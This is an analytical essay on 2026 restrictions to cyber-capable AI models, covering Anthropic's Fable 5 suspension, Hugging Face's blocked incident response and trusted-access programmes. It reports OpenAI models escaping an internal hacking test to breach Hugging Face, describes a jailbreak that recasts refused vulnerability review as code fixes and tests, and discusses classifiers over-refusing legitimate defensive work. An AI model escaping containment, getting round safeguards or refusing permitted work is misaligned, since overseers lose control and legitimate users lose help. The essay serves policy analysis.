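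The lag changes the result of the earlier break-even example, in which a fifth of attempts came from attackers without a substitute and the restriction stopped 80% of those. If the restriction lasts a year but a substitute becomes available to everyone after five months, *s* averages about 8% over the year instead of 20%. The success rate of the remaining attacks then has to rise by only about 7%, instead of 19%, to cancel the benefit. Defenders can use the substitute too, so the restriction should also hinder them less after five months. But it still hinders defenders who can't easily switch as much as before, even though most of its benefit has gone. This is a reason to review a restriction whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

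The best models also keep improving, so attackers who catch up with one model may still be behind the next. On 1 December, AISI announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test it had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". As long as the lag lasts, a developer that restricts each new generation could therefore keep attackers a few months behind, even though each restriction soon loses its effect.

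### Two readings of the same attacks

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argued in mid-2026 that restricting access was failing. It said attackers already had open models that were good at finding flaws, while defenders whom Anthropic had not selected had to wait for the best tools. It cited a test by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair, in which all eight models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. One was a very small model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

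But Aisle gave the models the relevant code. An attacker would normally have to find it first among perhaps millions of lines, so the test left out much of the work. The R Street Institute also cites results from CyberGym, a test in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The institute fairly treats these scores as evidence that the public model was already highly capable, but Mythos Preview failed only about half as often.

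The autumn attacks fit the institute's argument, since attackers did great damage with cheap models. A supporter of restrictions could draw the opposite conclusion, because most of the known attackers used mid-tier models against old weaknesses. The NCSC also saw nothing new in their methods, as one would expect if they couldn't get the strongest models. Those models may not have been completely out of reach, though, since Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO warns cybersecurity naivety must end* (2026).

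The disagreement depends on what these attackers would have done with free access to Mythos. If old weaknesses and a cheap model were enough for their purposes, they might have ignored it, in which case the restriction neither failed nor succeeded against them. If they would have used it to find new flaws, the restriction prevented some attacks. The records can't show which is true, because no comparable group of attackers had unrestricted access.

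The records also omit the attackers whom restrictions affected most, because those who gave up after a refusal have no victims and so appear in no incident report. Researchers told Axios that restricted access, high costs and a lack of reason to change methods had kept many criminals from adopting AI until the summer of 2026. This suggests that restrictions slowed some of them, but it is the researchers' judgement, and they did not separate the effect of restrictions from that of cost. Skilled attackers who run private models, and so avoid the restrictions, are also missing because they leave no transcripts.

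The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro may provide better evidence. If attackers had been held back by lack of access to a model this strong, attacks on previously unknown flaws should increase over the following months. If they don't, attackers may never have needed the model, or defenders may have used the five months to repair the flaws it could have found. In the second case, the restriction would have worked as its supporters hoped.

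## Three cases from 2026 in which defenders lost access

In three widely reported episodes in 2026, defenders or ordinary users lost access to AI models. In June a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone. In July Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share AI models, tried to use hosted models to investigate a break-in on its own servers, but safety classifiers stopped it. In October some customers of OpenCode, a coding service, had to cancel the keys they used to reach hosted models because an intruder may have copied them.

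### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in mid-July, with the help of a language model that separates real alarms from the daily noise. Over a weekend, AI agents had stolen passwords and access keys and moved through several of the company's internal systems. Staff had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agents had done, which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys.

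Hugging Face says that its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of the attacker's commands and exploit code. A classifier has little chance of judging such a request correctly, because the defender is sending it the attacker's own text. In the student competition, models from 2024 refused none of the requests for log analysis. Either of two differences could explain the refusals at Hugging Face: developers have added stricter classifiers since 2024, and Hugging Face's log probably contained much more working attack code than the students' logs did. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or say how many requests they blocked.

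Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own hardware. They finished in hours what Hugging Face says would usually take days. Hugging Face seems to be comparing this with an investigation by hand, not with one using a hosted model that didn't refuse, so the comparison doesn't show how much the refusals delayed the work. Because staff had a good substitute, they may have lost little more than the time spent on failed requests and on setting up the other model. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which is a reason to prefer a local model for this work even when hosted models don't refuse.

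A firm without a substitute could have taken days rather than hours to analyse the log. Until it finished, it would not have known which credentials the intruder held. It could have replaced all of them as a precaution, and Hugging Face did begin replacing more than it knew to be affected, but replacing every credential is a large job for a small team in the middle of an attack.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for a firm without a rack of top-end chips. Another replied that four Nvidia Sparks, which are small desktop computers, could run GLM-5.2. Neither reported a test. Hugging Face had the chips, and its staff work with open-weight models every day, so few victims could have switched more easily. The harm it suffered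 is probably close to the minimum for a lockout of this kind.

### An intruder that no public restriction covered

Hugging Face wrote its account without knowing which model had attacked it. It noted that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while guardrails had blocked Hugging Face's own work. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It said the models had got out of an internal test of hacking ability that it was running with reduced refusals.

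Since OpenAI's disclosure, the attack fits the argument that restrictions bind only the law-abiding less well than it did in Hugging Face's first account. No outsider had evaded a restriction or found a substitute for a restricted model, because OpenAI had relaxed the restrictions itself for its own test. Stricter or looser safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have affected this attack. The obvious remedy is to contain and monitor such tests better, which OpenAI says it is doing and is slowing its research somewhat. Better containment doesn't restrict outside defenders.

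Supporters of restrictions could cite the incident in their favour. Models without their usual safeguards broke into the servers of a technically expert company, and a criminal with the same unrestricted models might do the same. OpenAI had deliberately left off the classifiers it uses on its public products. In its disclosure, OpenAI doesn't report repeating the test with the classifiers on, so readers can't tell from it whether they would have stopped the attack.

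Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it has passed its findings on to the providers. OpenAI has since admitted the company to its trusted access programme. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with an open-weight model when the two companies' security teams first spoke, so the new access can help only with later work.

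*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that people who think open models help defenders more than attackers cite the Hugging Face case. The same article describes an attack that began on 25 September, in which one person's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The attacker used DeepSeek models and Claude Code, and spent about $5,000, or $50 per breach. Attackers can use the same kind of cheap model that helped Hugging Face, so that case alone cannot show which side gains more.

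### OpenCode and the exposed keys

OpenCode makes an AI agent for programmers. It also runs Console, an optional service in which a team stores the key to its account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its members can use the models without seeing the key. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), an intruder reached one of the company's old systems on the night of 16 October and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users. In an email to those users, quoted in Poireault's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), the company said it had been taking the system out of service.

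Forlini tells this story straight after Hugging Face's and introduces it with the words "the same thing happened", which could suggest that hosted models refused to help OpenCode too. The company's email and its post of 17 October, as The Hacker News and Poireault report them, are about exposed keys and how to replace them, not about a model refusing a request. They don't show what, if anything, a provider blocked, or whether trusted access then solved the problem. Unless OpenCode documents a refusal, its case should not count as a second lockout like the one at Hugging Face.

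Such an account would be valuable because OpenCode was in the situation where a refusal does the most harm. On 18 October its co-founder, Dax Raad, said attackers had been trying continuously for 48 hours to get into its systems. The company could say which models its staff used during those hours, what they asked and how long any refusal delayed them.

Some of OpenCode's customers lost access. A stolen key works for anyone who holds it until the provider cancels it, so these customers had to revoke their keys, create new ones and update every program that used the old ones. Several also reported charges for usage that was not theirs. The largest claim was $1,700, and another user described about €200 of Google usage followed by the suspension of the project. These figures come from the users themselves. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed", and it has not said how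 many people 1.4% of Console users represents. Forlini applies the percentage to all OpenCode users, which would make the breach much larger, since OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July.

The case may still bear on restrictions indirectly. OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation here means collecting a model's answers in huge numbers to train a rival model. The Hacker News reports Anthropic's claim that the laboratories behind such campaigns reach its models through fake accounts, which they create with stolen credit cards, login details and harvested keys. If the thieves wanted OpenCode's keys for this purpose, keeping certain users out of hosted models also harmed other customers by making their keys worth stealing.

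But a key would be worth stealing even if AI companies gave everyone access, because the thief can use an expensive service that someone else pays for. OpenCode has not explained how distillation and the breach are connected, so the theft may have had nothing to do with restrictions.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to selected defenders, on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about its researchers' report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

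Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

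The order required government approval before Anthropic offered either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order's terms allowed American citizens to keep using both models. But in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising that the order in effect meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, the government meant to cut off American defenders too, and Anthropic's inability to check nationality was not the only reason they lost access.

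### The government's reasons

Much of what is public about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. Anthropic says the order did not specify the national security concern. Fortune reports that officials rejected Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as simple and said it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that concern about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly played a part.

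In Axios's fuller account, an official said that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. The official said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration, which first wanted to be sure that its own security agencies were well enough protected. A person familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the order would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem, the company had fixed it or paused access.

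This argument is stronger than a complaint about one harmless jailbreak, because only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from Mythos-level hacking ability. Any bypass is therefore some evidence that the safeguards are weak, even if the first people to use it obtained nothing dangerous. The same bypass on a less capable model would matter less. But the argument justifies a shutdown only if attackers could extend the bypass to much harder tasks.

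In its retest, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. If the retest is accurate, Amazon's results gave attackers no uplift. But the official's argument depends on whether the technique could get more dangerous work out of Fable 5 than out of a weaker model, which the retest did not measure.

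Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gave a partial answer in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, a short demonstration that a flaw is real. He said nobody could give the model all of Linux's core code and get back every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. An independent team could have tested this by trying to extend Amazon's method to harder targets. The US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios does not give the results.

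Stamos also led the open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The letter says that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, but most signatories had probably not seen Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter and had read the report, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read it. The signatures are good evidence that security professionals valued the models, but weak evidence about what Amazon had found. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after presenting them as a threat.

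On 18 June, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the missing evidence. They asked whether the capability was unique to these models, whether open-weight models still in public use also had it, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would persuade officials to restore access.

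### Finding, fixing and testing flaws

Moussouris founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of flaws in their software. Anthropic had privately shared Amazon's report with her and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked the models to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

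She thinks the researchers found no real bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She argues that a developer cannot remove this ability from a model without making it worse at repairing software.

The three steps are hard to separate. Suppose a program crashes whenever someone enters a name longer than 256 characters. To repair it, a model has to add a check on the name's length, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. To test the repair, the model has to write a script that enters a name of 257 characters. The repaired program rejects the name, but the script will crash every unrepaired copy. A developer can train the model to refuse requests to look for flaws, but a user who asks for repairs and tests will learn much the same thing.

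Her argument is convincing for this part of defensive work, but it doesn't cover everything that classifiers block. Crashing a program is not the same as taking control of it. To break into a company, an attacker usually needs a reliable exploit, often several that work in sequence, and a way to reach the vulnerable machines. The programmers who repair the flaw seldom need any of these. Penetration testers do, but a developer could give them separate access. The developer could then accept Moussouris's point about repairs and still keep the public from using its model to build chains of exploits.

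Moussouris also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. The new classifier nearly always blocks the technique, so she was wrong that Anthropic could not suppress it. But the change did weaken the model for defence, as she predicted, because the extra false refusals affect routine coding and debugging. She points out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this is the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for access to Mythos.

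Neither she nor Anthropic says how many more requests the new classifier flags. Opus 4.8, which answers the flagged requests, found all the flaws in Amazon's report, so defenders with problems of that difficulty may lose very little. They lose more when a flaw is so subtle that only Fable 5 would have found it. Attackers would also gain most from Fable 5 on those flaws, so the classifier hinders both attackers and defenders most on the hardest work.

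Anthropic has since moved part of the way towards Moussouris's position. By September it was letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what Fable 5 refused to do in Amazon's test. The stricter rule, meant to block a technique that Anthropic considered harmless, lasted about three months and made routine repairs harder.

### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, after the government approved them on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners at the end of the month. Anthropic had suspended both models only three days after releasing them, so probably few security teams had come to depend on them.

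The direct loss to users of Fable 5 was probably small. Its classifiers already sent much advanced security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Defenders could also use GPT-5.5. They did lose Fable 5's help with permitted tasks, including ordinary programming, during which people also fix security flaws.

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so it was a greater loss to the defenders who had it. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models. If those included the older Mythos Preview, these defenders lost only the improvement from one version to the next. Otherwise, they went at least two weeks without what was by far their best tool for finding flaws.

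Critics of the order said that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, and also that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Korman's objection that the letter contradicts itself has some merit, because defenders could easily have switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 if those models were equally good. The two claims could both be true if Amazon's tasks were easy enough for many models and Fable 5 is better at harder ones. But then Anthropic's retest gives little reassurance about the harder tasks, and the case for keeping Fable 5 online depends on how well its safeguards cover those tasks.

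Attackers probably lost little too. Moussouris says that Chinese users switched to GPT-5.5 and other capable models and did not slow down. She offers no data, but three days was little time to build an attack around Fable 5, and its classifiers would have blocked most attempts to use it for hacking. Because neither side lost much, the suspension probably had a small direct effect on total risk.

The order's indirect effects may have been larger. Axios reported that in early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with officials every day. One person familiar with the order had called it "a de-facto licensing regime". Moussouris thinks that every American developer now has a reason to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid becoming the next target. Anthropic's new classifier shows that the pressure can have this effect. If other developers also began blocking harmless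 requests to satisfy officials, the harm to defenders would last much longer than 19 days.

Developers also cannot tell from the public accounts what they would have to do to avoid a similar order. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more, but Anthropic said CAISI's researchers praised both versions. Both could be true if the researchers liked the safeguards in general but wanted a better block on Amazon's technique. Neither account includes the standard that the final version had to meet.

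### Looking for an effect on repairs and attacks

The Hugging Face case shows that classifiers can lock out a legitimate defender during an intrusion, and the June order shows that even vetted defenders can lose a model overnight. Neither shows how often this happens, and published cases could overstate or understate the problem. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it had some interest in publicising the success of one. Companies that get all the help they need from a hosted model have no lockout to report, while those that are locked out and then recover badly may prefer to say nothing.

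Counts of attacks don't show whether total harm rose. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use between January and 17 November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. By its own account, it covers only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. It names a model for only 119 of the 289 attacks recorded since 2023, so for most of them readers can't tell whether the attacker used a restricted model. The increase also coincides with better models, cheaper agents and more public attention, so attributing it to defenders' loss of access would be a mistake.

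Neither Hugging Face, Anthropic nor Moussouris gives a figure for late repairs or for attacks that succeeded because of them.

The June suspension is one of the better opportunities to measure at least the delay in repairs, because it began and ended on known dates and for reasons unrelated to how busy defenders were. Anthropic and its partners could compare how many serious flaws each organisation found and repaired per week during and after the suspension. They could also compare the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June with those that waited longer.

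The comparison would have weaknesses. Three days of use before the suspension are too few to establish a normal rate of repair. The government chose which organisations regained access first, and those may have had larger security teams than the rest. Some of the partners will also have switched to other models, which would make the effect of losing Mythos 5 look smaller, although partners would also switch in any future suspension. A change in the number of breaches would be even harder to detect, because victims often discover an intrusion weeks or months later. The repair records could still show whether losing the model slowed repairs, and by how much.

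## Giving vetted defenders the unrestricted model

In the break-even example, restriction did more harm than good when defenders lost a useful tool along with the attackers. Trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions, could prevent that loss. If a company admitted every defender and no attacker, it would still block attackers who lack a substitute, and the remaining attacks would succeed less often because defenders would have a tool that attackers did not.

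The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argued for this approach, which it calls differential access, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), about a year before the largest programmes began. It describes three versions, in which developers would promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones by vetting users, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even in the strictest version, the institute wants some defenders to have access so that they can prepare before attackers obtain something similar.

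### The programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost. Organisations that joined in the June expansion had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

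Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first relaxed the safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", which gives many security teams a reason to apply.

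OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for hacking tasks. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it supports | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Blocks most multi-stage attacks |
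| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing as well | Blocks ransomware and physical damage |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Testing critical infrastructure, with the fewest blocks | US government helps review applicants |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | No specialised hacking models |
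| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic's access tiers differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports the company's results from a test of multi-stage attacks. The public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and those on Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. A criminal who got into Defense Access would therefore get fairly little help with this kind of attack, while one with Red Team Access would have practically the unrestricted model. The test did not measure how often Defense Access still refuses legitimate work.

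OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams, but Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable general models. Blue members who want fewer refusals have to switch to another model, such as GPT-6 Sol. Vetting still gives them a better choice of models than the public has.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first only to selected Red customers. It rates the model "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on its own scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploits can help defenders decide what to repair first, because a flaw that gives an intruder control of a machine is more urgent than one that only looks dangerous. In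 OpenAI's work on Firefox, for instance, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known issues were more serious than reported.

### How the companies check defenders

Vetting gives a company some of the context that a classifier lacks. For Defense Access, Anthropic accepts infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI asks applicants about their security work and considers how much they could improve security more widely.

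Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must be adults with a paid account and must verify their identity. They also need a hardware security key, a physical device for signing in, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get into the account. Approved users still have to switch on the looser safeguards, which prevents an organisation from applying them to all its traffic by accident.

A user's purpose is harder to check than their identity. OpenAI requires users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but a request to break into a server can look the same whether or not its owner has agreed. The companies therefore also monitor use and keep some safeguards in place. In mid-2026, OpenAI still blocked vetted users from activity such as credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

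Monitoring can keep defenders from using the model on sensitive data. Anthropic requires enrolled organisations to let it retain their data, though Todd reports that the company plans an option without retention. Some companies cannot send stolen passwords or patient records to an outside supplier that will store them, even if they trust the model. OpenAI lets some customers avoid ordinary data retention, but they must arrange this separately and set up another form of safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

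The checks also take time. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days and Red Team applications within a few weeks. This is fast enough for a team planning its work but too slow for one with an intruder in its network. OpenAI, for example, admitted Hugging Face only after its investigation had begun. A defender who expects to need a less restricted model in an emergency has to apply beforehand.

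### From found flaws to installed repairs

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owners of the affected computers install a patch. Before they can, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives figures for most of these steps, covering more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned with Mythos Preview.

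| Flaws rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some reported flaws had skipped the earlier steps because maintainers asked Anthropic to send findings unchecked. Even so, the table shows two large delays: reviewers had checked only 28% of the findings, and maintainers had patched only 14% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic said that many reports were recent, that maintainers sometimes patched flaws without announcing it, and that open-source maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

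The number of patches was still low months later. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to open-source projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is at most 13% of those 1,596. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure of 421, or at most 26%. Garrity criticised the company for publishing records that disagree.

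VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings, to 37,966, but Anthropic had marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells tools for deciding which flaws to repair first, so it has an interest in arguing that finding more flaws is not enough. Anthropic had updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, so some recent repairs may be missing.

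Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be unimportant or wrong. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. A model that finds flaws faster than people can judge them may delay fixes for the serious ones.

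The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). According to Anthropic's survey, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but fewer than half of the partners that answered disclosed how many they had patched. The programme's largest benefit may therefore be one that outsiders cannot measure. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Publishing the number of repairs at each company would help attackers much less than publishing the details of unpatched flaws.

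Companies seem to repair flaws much faster when they control the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast mainly because they did not have to coordinate with volunteers. Those flaws may have been easier or less serious than the ones in open-source software, so the comparison doesn't show that Opus 4.7, the weaker model, is as useful as Mythos Preview. But it suggests that many defenders would gain more from extra people to write and test patches than from a better model for finding flaws.

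Organisations may not install a patch even when it is finished. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, describes a study by the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the cases Verizon counted, and repairs were taking longer than before. They had more reason than usual to fix these flaws, though the study was not specifically about flaws found by AI. Installing a patch is much easier for a browser that updates itself than for a water plant that has to stop a pump to update its controller.

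VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic by November. This might mean that early repairs worked, or that attackers would have ignored most of the flaws anyway. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of the year, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks Glasswing prevented.

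The companies have since put more effort into repairs. Anthropic initially gave $100 million in credits for using its model and only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, including work on patches, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. An OpenAI project pairs engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits with maintainers. According to TestingCatalog, the engineers remove duplicate reports, reassess severity and write patches before the maintainers see the final work. Their work addresses the shortage of labour more directly than another model would.

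The US government has also set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the response to flaws found with AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought officials had overstated what it could do, but that it might help organisations decide what to patch first. In October, discussing Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

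### The length of the head start

The slow repairs matter more if attackers soon obtain a similar model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws. At the earlier rate of progress, a model this good at exploits would have appeared around November 2026. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

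Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than public models, but it is unclear by how much. On the CyberGym test of known vulnerabilities, it failed about half as often as the public Opus 4.6. Mozilla's results suggest a larger difference. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

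If the model's advantage was mainly in writing exploits, withholding it probably hindered attackers more than defenders, since programmers rarely need an exploit to fix a flaw. Penetration testers would have lost the most among defenders, along with teams that have more flaws than they can fix and need to know which are dangerous.

In June Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the newer Mythos 5 on three simulated networks in November, slightly sooner than expected. Defenders therefore had a head start of about seven months from the launch of Glasswing, at least in the abilities those simulations test. By then Anthropic had marked 217 open-source flaws as fixed and had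 a backlog of tens of thousands of findings. Some of those findings are duplicates or mistakes, but attackers with Kimi can now search the same public code.

OpenAI's restricted models have a smaller lead over its public ones. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most hacking tasks. If Irregular is right, Red members benefit mainly because GPT-6 Cyber refuses less, and an attacker who found a reliable jailbreak for Astra would have most of the same abilities.

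### HAWK and flaws found before deployment

Early access is most valuable when defenders can remove a flaw before anyone depends on the flawed system. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

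Halving a signature scheme's strength in bits makes an attack far more than twice as easy. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At 64 bits, it takes about 2⁶⁴, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer and within reach of a wealthy organisation. The model found this attack on HAWK in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it.

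HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so no one had to write a patch or rely on customers to install it. If the weakness had been found after browsers, banks and device makers adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it in every product that used it. An attacker who found the weakness first could have kept it secret and waited for them to adopt HAWK.

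This is good evidence for giving defenders strong models early, but weaker evidence for keeping those models from everyone else. The benefit came from the researcher's access and didn't depend on attackers lacking it. With open access, another cryptographer might have found the attack sooner, when attackers would still have had no working system to use it against. The case for exclusive access is stronger for software already in use, because an attacker could exploit a flaw before the maintainers finished the patch.

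### Defenders who are left out

Small organisations lost the most from Glasswing's early selection. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, head of security at Aisle, argues that small companies, unlike large ones, can't make up for a missing tool with staff and money. She accepts that restricting a model can slow the spread of hacking skills to people who lack them. Aisle would probably benefit from wider access, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

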